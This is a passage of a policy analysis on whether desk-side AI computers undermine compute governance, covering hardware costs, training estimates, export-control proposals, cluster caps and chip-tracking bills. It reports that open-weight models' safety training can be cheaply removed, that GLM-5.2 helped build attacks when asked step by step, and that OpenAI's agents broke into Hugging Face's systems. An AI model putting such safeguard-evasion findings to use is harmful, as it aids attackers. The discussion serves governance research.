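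Speed is the larger loss. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. Most tokens in such a run are text that the agent rereads at each step, which a desk-side machine can keep in its cache. If the model writes 1% of the 100 million tokens, a Mac Studio generating about 20 tokens per second with a model of this size would need 14 hours to write them, plus time to read new text. AISI ran ten attempts per model. A data center can run all ten at once, but one Mac would need about six days because it gains little from running several at a time.

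The Firefox attacks would take longer. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.3 costs the same, $1,000 pays for about 2.2 billion tokens, and a Mac would have to generate tokens for nearly two weeks to produce one attack. That would deter someone who wants hundreds of attacks quickly, but not a patient attacker with one target.

### Training a model from scratch

Training is much further out of reach. The number of machines that a developer needs is

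machines needed = total operations ÷ (speed of one machine × utilization × seconds available)

Utilization is the share of a machine's peak speed that the training run really uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. A DGX Spark does about 100 trillion operations per second by Willison's figure, and a year has 31.5 million seconds. At full utilization, 6,700 Sparks could do the work in a year. At a more realistic 30%, the number is

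2.1 × 10^25 ÷ (10^14 × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 22,000

At $7,500 to $10,000 each, they would cost $165 million to $220 million. About 2,200 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips could do the same work at the same utilization. The table shows the formula's results for other models, again at 30% utilization for one year. The operation counts are estimates from Epoch AI, which calls those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

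| Model | Release | Training operations | DGX Sparks for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4,400 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6,100 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 22,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 70,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 530,000 |

DeepSeek V3.2 is a better yardstick than GPT-4 for what such a cluster could achieve. It took a fifth as many operations to train and is far more capable, with an ECI of 146 compared with 126. Better methods therefore reduce the number of machines needed to reach a given level of ability. Even so, 4,400 Sparks would cost at least $33 million, too much for a personal computer.

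The real numbers would be higher because the links between Sparks are slow. Training even a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 140 GB for its weights and the training algorithm's records, more than the 128 GB in a Spark. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. At the same number of bytes per parameter, one copy would need about 19 TB, or 150 Sparks, before counting intermediate results. Those machines would have to exchange results within each layer through ports 36 times slower than the links between Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and utilization would fall while they waited for data. If it fell from 30% to 10%, the developer would need 67,000 Sparks instead of 22,000.

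Training over the internet is possible when sites combine their updates only about once every hundred steps. This method avoids much of this traffic, but only if every site can hold a full copy of the model. In late 2024, Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on about a trillion tokens. The training used ordinary internet links to connect up to 14 servers on three continents, but each server had eight H100s, which are data-center GPUs.

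Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10^22 operations for INTELLECT-1, or one 350th of GPT-4's total. Other groups have since started larger runs, but a run with ten times as many operations as INTELLECT-1 would use only a 35th of GPT-4's total. By the formula above, 63 Sparks could do INTELLECT-1's arithmetic in a year, so a determined group of hobbyists could train a model of that size, but it would be years behind the frontier.

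### Adapting a model on one machine

Fine-tuning takes far less computation than training from scratch because it starts from a model the developer has already trained. A common method leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small set of additional ones, so it needs little more memory than running the model does. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with ten million tokens of examples, roughly a hundred books, takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, a five-millionth of what GPT-4's training took. One DGX Spark at 30% utilization would finish in about 39 hours.

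Some kinds of adaptation are too slow on a desk-side machine. For example, generating a million answers of 1,000 tokens each for reinforcement learning would take more than a year and a half at 20 tokens per second.

Researchers removed Llama 2 Chat's safety training for $200, and AISI says that people who have a model's weights can often easily reverse its training to refuse harmful requests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals by changing only its prompts and not the weights, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In those tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models that CAISI tested.

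Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable, so it lags just as far behind the closed models. But the closed models refuse some requests, so an older model without refusals may be more useful to someone with a harmful purpose than a newer one that refuses to help.

### Which aims of governance this affects

Desk-side machines hardly affect rules on training. A government that wants to know who is building frontier models, or to slow them down, can keep watching data centers, since training even a model on the scale of DeepSeek V3.2 would take thousands of Sparks. Desk-side machines hardly affect limits on large AI services either, since a company with a million customers would not choose to serve them from Mac Studios.

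Desk-side machines make it harder to control how people use a finished model. AISI points out that monitoring users, filtering requests and banning accounts all require control over access to the model. A developer permanently loses that control when it publishes the weights. Companies that rent out data-center chips could in principle still ask customers who they are and what they are doing, but they can't do this when the model runs on a user's own Mac. GLM-5.3 is small enough to run on one machine and good enough to attack a browser.

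AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as a period when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before others get similar abilities without safeguards. By its figures, this period lasts four to seven months. An attacker limited to a single gaming card may have to wait up to a year, by Epoch's older estimate.

Defenders also benefit from private copies, which never send a victim's data to an outside company. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware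 gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The four-to-seven-month gap supports Papadatos's view for slow defenders and Delangue's for technology companies with their own security teams.

Governments that want to keep a dangerous ability off private machines have to act before a developer releases a model's weights. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain frontier models for cyber risk, but according to The Next Web, it covers only closed models so far.

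## 2024–2026: Proposals for where to draw the line

Once a model's weights are public, a government that still wants some control has to decide which computers its rules should cover. Think tanks, members of Congress and AI safety researchers have proposed different answers since 2024. This section compares them using the example of a law office that owns four Mac Studios, each with the M5 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory, and links them with Thunderbolt cables so that its clients' documents never leave the building. The machines cost $89,196 and together have 2 TB of memory, enough to hold the open-weight model Kimi K3. Their combined TPP is between 7,200 and 14,800, less than a single H100's.

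### Keeping the test of design and marketing

IAPS, the think tank that forecast how many gaming cards China could stockpile, advised BIS to keep exempting chips that their makers don't design or market for data centers. IAPS reasoned that chip designers adapt their products to any published limit, and it knew of no technical definition that would still work after they did. It wanted BIS to keep looking for one and eventually use it to replace the marketing test.

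Nvidia's behavior supports the argument. It set the RTX 4090 D's TPP 2% below one limit and reportedly set the RTX Pro 6000D's memory bandwidth 2 GB/s below another. A company can't adjust its marketing this finely, because it has to tell customers what a product is for.

The weakness is that a buyer can put a gaming card in a server room whatever its maker intended. To limit this, IAPS recommended that BIS refuse License Exception NAC to blacklisted companies and their close associates, and for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI work. The few US companies that make gaming cards would have to screen their buyers as a condition of using the exception. IAPS also recommended that Nvidia and others void the warranty and end support and software updates for cards they suspect of having been in data centers in countries of concern. Refusing the exception card by card would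 do more than the warranty threat, which hardly affects converted cards, but it would bring back a technical test without a published threshold. Makers would have no limit to design around, but they also couldn't know in advance which cards they may sell.

IAPS also wanted makers to build gaming cards that differ more clearly from data-center chips, and noted that they have a commercial reason to do so, since it pushes companies toward the expensive products. Apple doesn't have that reason because it sells no data-center chips that a powerful Mac could undercut, and it advertises how large a model its desktop can hold. The law office's Macs need neither a license nor an exception today, so the refusals IAPS proposed wouldn't affect them. IAPS was studying graphics cards, and the 512 GB Mac didn't exist yet.

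### Thresholds that include memory

IFP proposed that BIS control chips for running models based on either the HBM attached to them or their memory bandwidth. Fixed limits go out of date, so IFP also proposed that BIS update them regularly, with advice from a technical team at the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI. According to IFP, engineers in the industry could see almost a year ahead that the H20 would matter for frontier models, but nobody in the government was responsible for spotting such developments.

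Frequent updates would still lead to frequent redesigns, the problem IAPS raised, but a redesign does less harm if the limit applies to a property that matters for the work. The RTX 4090 D lost no writing speed under the limit on arithmetic, while the RTX 5090 D V2 apparently lost a quarter of its speed under the limit on memory bandwidth. A maker can redesign a card to meet a bandwidth limit, but the buyer then gets a slower machine for running models.

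Neither version of the proposal would affect the law office. Its Macs contain no HBM, and each has a memory bandwidth of about 1,200 GB/s, below the 1,400 GB/s that press reports gave as the government's limit in 2025. An RTX 5090 exceeds that limit at 1,792 GB/s, although it has a sixteenth of the memory of one Mac. The four Macs together have about 4,800 GB/s, the same as an H200, but a per-chip limit would not apply to the total. A limit low enough to cover one M5 Ultra would also cover the RTX 5090.

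BIS could add memory capacity to the test, for example by covering any machine with more than 256 GB of memory that it can read faster than 800 GB/s. That would catch the office's Macs and the DGX Station but not the H100, which has only 80 GB, so the memory test would have to supplement TPP. It would also catch some ordinary server processors that run databases. The office could avoid the test by buying eight Macs with 256 GB, which cost slightly less.

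### A cap on clusters

Another approach is to count the computing power in one place or on one network. The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI that far exceeds people at all mental tasks. MIRI was still promoting it in May 2026, when it published a shorter version, *Summary* (2026).

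The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. For models that existed before the treaty, further training could use at most 10^23 operations. To enforce these limits, governments would move every large cluster of AI chips into facilities that inspectors can visit. A cluster counts as large if it exceeds 16 "H100-equivalents":

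H100-equivalents = total TPP of all chips in the cluster ÷ 15,840

The cap is 253,440 TPP, about 1/47 of the threshold in BIS's November rule. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines containing them exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network at any speed.

Scher and colleagues set the cap at 16 H100s so that ordinary people wouldn't exceed it by accident. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own them. The cap also slows cheating, because 16 H100s running at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

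The table converts the cap into desk-side machines, using the TPP estimates and late-2026 prices given earlier. The H100 price is from 2025.

| Hardware | TPP each | Most machines allowed | Their total memory | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 16 | 1.3 TB | $500,000 |
| DGX Station | 40,000–54,000 | 4–6 | 3.0–4.5 TB | $320,000–$480,000 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | About 8,000 | 31 | 3.0 TB | $500,000, without computers |
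| DGX Spark | About 2,000 | 126 | 16 TB | $0.9–1.3 million |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 512 GB | 1,800–3,700 | 68–140 | 35–72 TB | $1.5–3.1 million |

The law office's four Macs amount to 3% to 6% of the cap. Running continuously at full speed, they would take roughly four to eight and a half months to reach 10^22 operations, where the treaty starts to require approval.

But a cap on arithmetic does little to determine which models a cluster can run. Sixteen H100s don't have enough memory for Kimi K3 at 4 bits, whereas the office's four Macs do. A cluster of Macs within the cap could hold between 17 and 35 copies of it. Scher and colleagues considered memory and decided that computing speed matters more, which is reasonable for a treaty about training, since they want people to keep using existing models.

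The definition of a cluster fits desk-side machines less well. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. A Thunderbolt 5 cable carries 80 gigabits per second and the DGX Spark's port carries 200, so any two machines linked this way count as a cluster and are exempt only because the cluster is small. Chips in the same place count even without a link. The draft's definition of an AI chip may include hardware that can be repurposed for AI, and it leaves the details to an annex. On a broad reading, a film studio with 150 unconnected Mac Studios would have to register, and so would a gaming café with 48 RTX 4090s.

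*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommended that governments exempt small-scale computing and regularly review which hardware they control. Scher and colleagues later proposed a specific cap of 16 H100-equivalents. Reviews matter because better methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year, so the cap would have to fall just as fast to keep the same protection. It would reach the level of the law office's four Macs in about three years and that of a single Mac in four or five. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, that it's unclear whether governments could monitor them, and that doing so would be morally undesirable in any case.

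The treaty would try to stop training methods from improving by restricting research that makes general AI models more capable. Inspectors would check that approved training runs use only methods on an official list. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and they concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. The proposal therefore leaves private computers unrestricted by heavily restricting a fairly small profession. If the research continued despite the restrictions, the exemption for small clusters would become less safe every year.

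### How anyone would find a small cluster

The treaty wouldn't require governments to find clusters below the cap, such as the law office's. Owners could keep them where they are as long as they didn't combine them into larger ones, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for banned training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone accumulates too many chips.

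Scher and colleagues list supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, electricity use, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers as ways to detect larger clusters. These methods suit data-center chips, which a few companies make and sell in large orders. They would work less well for a hidden cluster of Macs. A cluster of 140 M3 Ultra machines would draw about 24 kilowatts, based on the 160 to 180 watts a reviewer measured on one, and that would be hard to notice in an office building. Sales records would be a better clue, since few customers order a hundred machines with 512 GB of memory. But a buyer could spread the orders over several shops and months, and no government keeps a register of Macs.

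A run spread over many sites would be even harder to find. INTELLECT-1 was trained over ordinary internet links on servers that were each at half the cap. Together they had up to seven times the cap, and the run took about six times as many operations as the treaty allows without approval. The treaty would cover this group because its members worked together over a network, but an inspector who visited any one site would see a legal number of chips. Unless someone reported the project, the evidence would be in the network traffic or on the machines themselves.

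### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress have concentrated on the narrower problem of checking whether exported chips are where they should be. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Rep. Bill Huizenga introduced it that May, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42 to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*).

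In June Huizenga offered the bill as an addition to the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is looser than the original. The department would have a year, and could choose between several ways of checking that nobody has diverted a chip:

- regular inspections or stock counts at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from a US company, or another that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
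- signals between the chip and a trusted server that show roughly where the chip is;
- any other method that gives similar confidence.

IFP recommends the third method, which works by timing. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a signature that only it can produce. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 750 km away. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within that time can't be in China, which is more than 1,800 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The method shows only which country or region the chip is in, and IFP says it needs no new hardware.

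Huizenga's text covers products under the 3A090 and 4A090 entries and a few related ones, but excludes anything "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), only let the department narrow the bill in that way. Huizenga's text also doesn't apply to chips in the United States, and it doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware.

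The exclusion leaves a gap in the trade that the bill is meant to address. The RTX 5090s that Shenzhen workshops convert for servers would not need a location check, because Nvidia sells them as gaming cards. The server edition of the RTX Pro 6000 would need one, but the workstation edition, which uses the same chip, would not.

The bill does not cover the law office's Macs, and extending it to them would achieve little. A location check enforces rules about where hardware may go, and the Macs may go to China without a license. The check also works only when the chip is online. In a data center, a chip that stops responding is a warning sign, but private computers are often switched off or disconnected.

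By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the defense bill already contained it, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. On December 3, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to vote, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

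Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. The text Punchbowl News published has the same exclusion for products outside data centers. Roll Call (2026) quotes Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House committee, as saying the bill is "not about kids playing Halo on their televisions". If Congress passes the two bills, the marketing test that IAPS recommended as a temporary solution will become law.

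### Arguments over tracking chips

Supporters say export limits mean little if nobody knows where the chips end up. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, a Washington lobbying group that takes a hard line on China, argues that China has repeatedly smuggled advanced US chips and used them to power its AI models. The political case grew stronger in November with news about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia that US authorities are investigating for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

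In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association, SIA, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," a claim that now looks doubtful. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't confirm his account, so the only source is a politician who supports the bill. But on November 30 Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. CSET concluded in September that location signals were the cheapest of the methods, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado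 a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

Security is a more serious worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that, because makers sell the same chips in the United States, attackers who learn to exploit the mechanism could locate or even disable chips in sensitive government and military systems. Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches and hidden access would be a gift to hackers. He distinguished them from features the owner controls, such as finding a lost phone. Huizenga's text partly addresses this concern, since it doesn't direct the department to require anything that disables a chip or meaningfully weakens its security. But if makers put the tracking software in every chip they sell, American buyers would still have it, even though the law doesn't apply to them.

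Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, objects to a tracking rule because he expects it to drive chip buyers to Huawei. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he compares it to his 1998 vote to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, after which foreign makers began to sell satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But US export limits are a more direct cause of those sales than any tracking rule. Huizenga's text also lets the department waive the requirement if competition from foreign chips makes it too burdensome. IFP would go further and offer an incentive by giving chips whose location can be verified easier access to foreign markets.

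Some people consider the bill too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that inspections would be optional and "periodic", so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and the same problem would arise under any cap on clusters.

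The bill would also only reveal where a chip is, not stop it from working. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced processor and make each chip verify its license before it connects. Whether this could affect the law office would depend on how the bill defines "advanced". A TPP limit of 4,800 would exempt the M5 Ultra but quite possibly cover its successor.

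### The case against reaching private computers

If a government wanted to know what the law office does with its Macs, it would learn little from the fact that the office owns them, since people use the same machines to edit video. An inspector would have to see which model is running and perhaps what the lawyers ask it, so the inspection would expose the documents the office bought the machines to protect. That is much more intrusive than asking a cloud company for a list of its customers.

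Another objection is that people have a right to own computers. Montana's Right to Compute Act, adopted in 2025, treats private ownership and use of computers as part of the rights to property and free expression. The state may restrict either one only narrowly and for a compelling reason. The act doesn't bind the federal government or other states, and it would probably still allow limits on a clear danger. But Montana would have to show why four Macs are dangerous before regulating them.

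Enforcement would be difficult too. Owners of AMD's Strix Halo computers can remove any monitoring program by installing another operating system, and a monitoring program can't send reports from a machine without an internet connection. Apple could build checks into macOS, but the Macs it has already sold would keep running their current software. Makers could at most tell the government about unusually large orders, which would reveal a buyer of a hundred Macs but not a buyer of four.

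Nobody with a detailed proposal wants to monitor consumer computers. Even Scher and colleagues, who would accept a worldwide ban on some kinds of research, reject it. Nvidia has fought rules on its data-center chips and dismisses the smuggling of its products as negligible compared with the computing power China already has. Apple doesn't seem to have taken a public position, and has little reason to, since none of these proposals would affect a Mac today.

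### Regulating developers and releases instead

If desk-side machines stay unregulated, governments have to work through the companies that train models, publish them or rent out chips. BIS's November rule already applies this approach to companies that rent out chips. Training is also practical to regulate because it still takes thousands of chips.

Released models are harder to control, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. The treaty would let people keep using these models and prevent only large changes to them, by limiting further training to 10^23 operations. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with ten million tokens of examples takes about 1/25,000 of that limit, so an office could still remove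 a model's safety training without breaking the treaty.

Scher and colleagues also say that if just running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would need to control its use as well, which would be more invasive. They therefore want development to stop before anyone trains such a model. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest it may already be too late to stop before models are capable of ordinary hacking.

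A US law on releases wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised against restricting open weights for the time being, citing their benefits for research and competition. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

The best answer to the point that published models can't be recalled is that they fall behind newer ones. If developers stopped publishing strong models tomorrow, the law office would keep Kimi K3 for good, but after two years the model would be well over two years behind the best closed models, compared with several months today. Defenders with access to the newest models would have that much more time to find and fix weaknesses. The extra time helps little where nobody installs the fixes, and gaining it depends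 on Chinese developers stopping as well, which would take an agreement between the United States and China.
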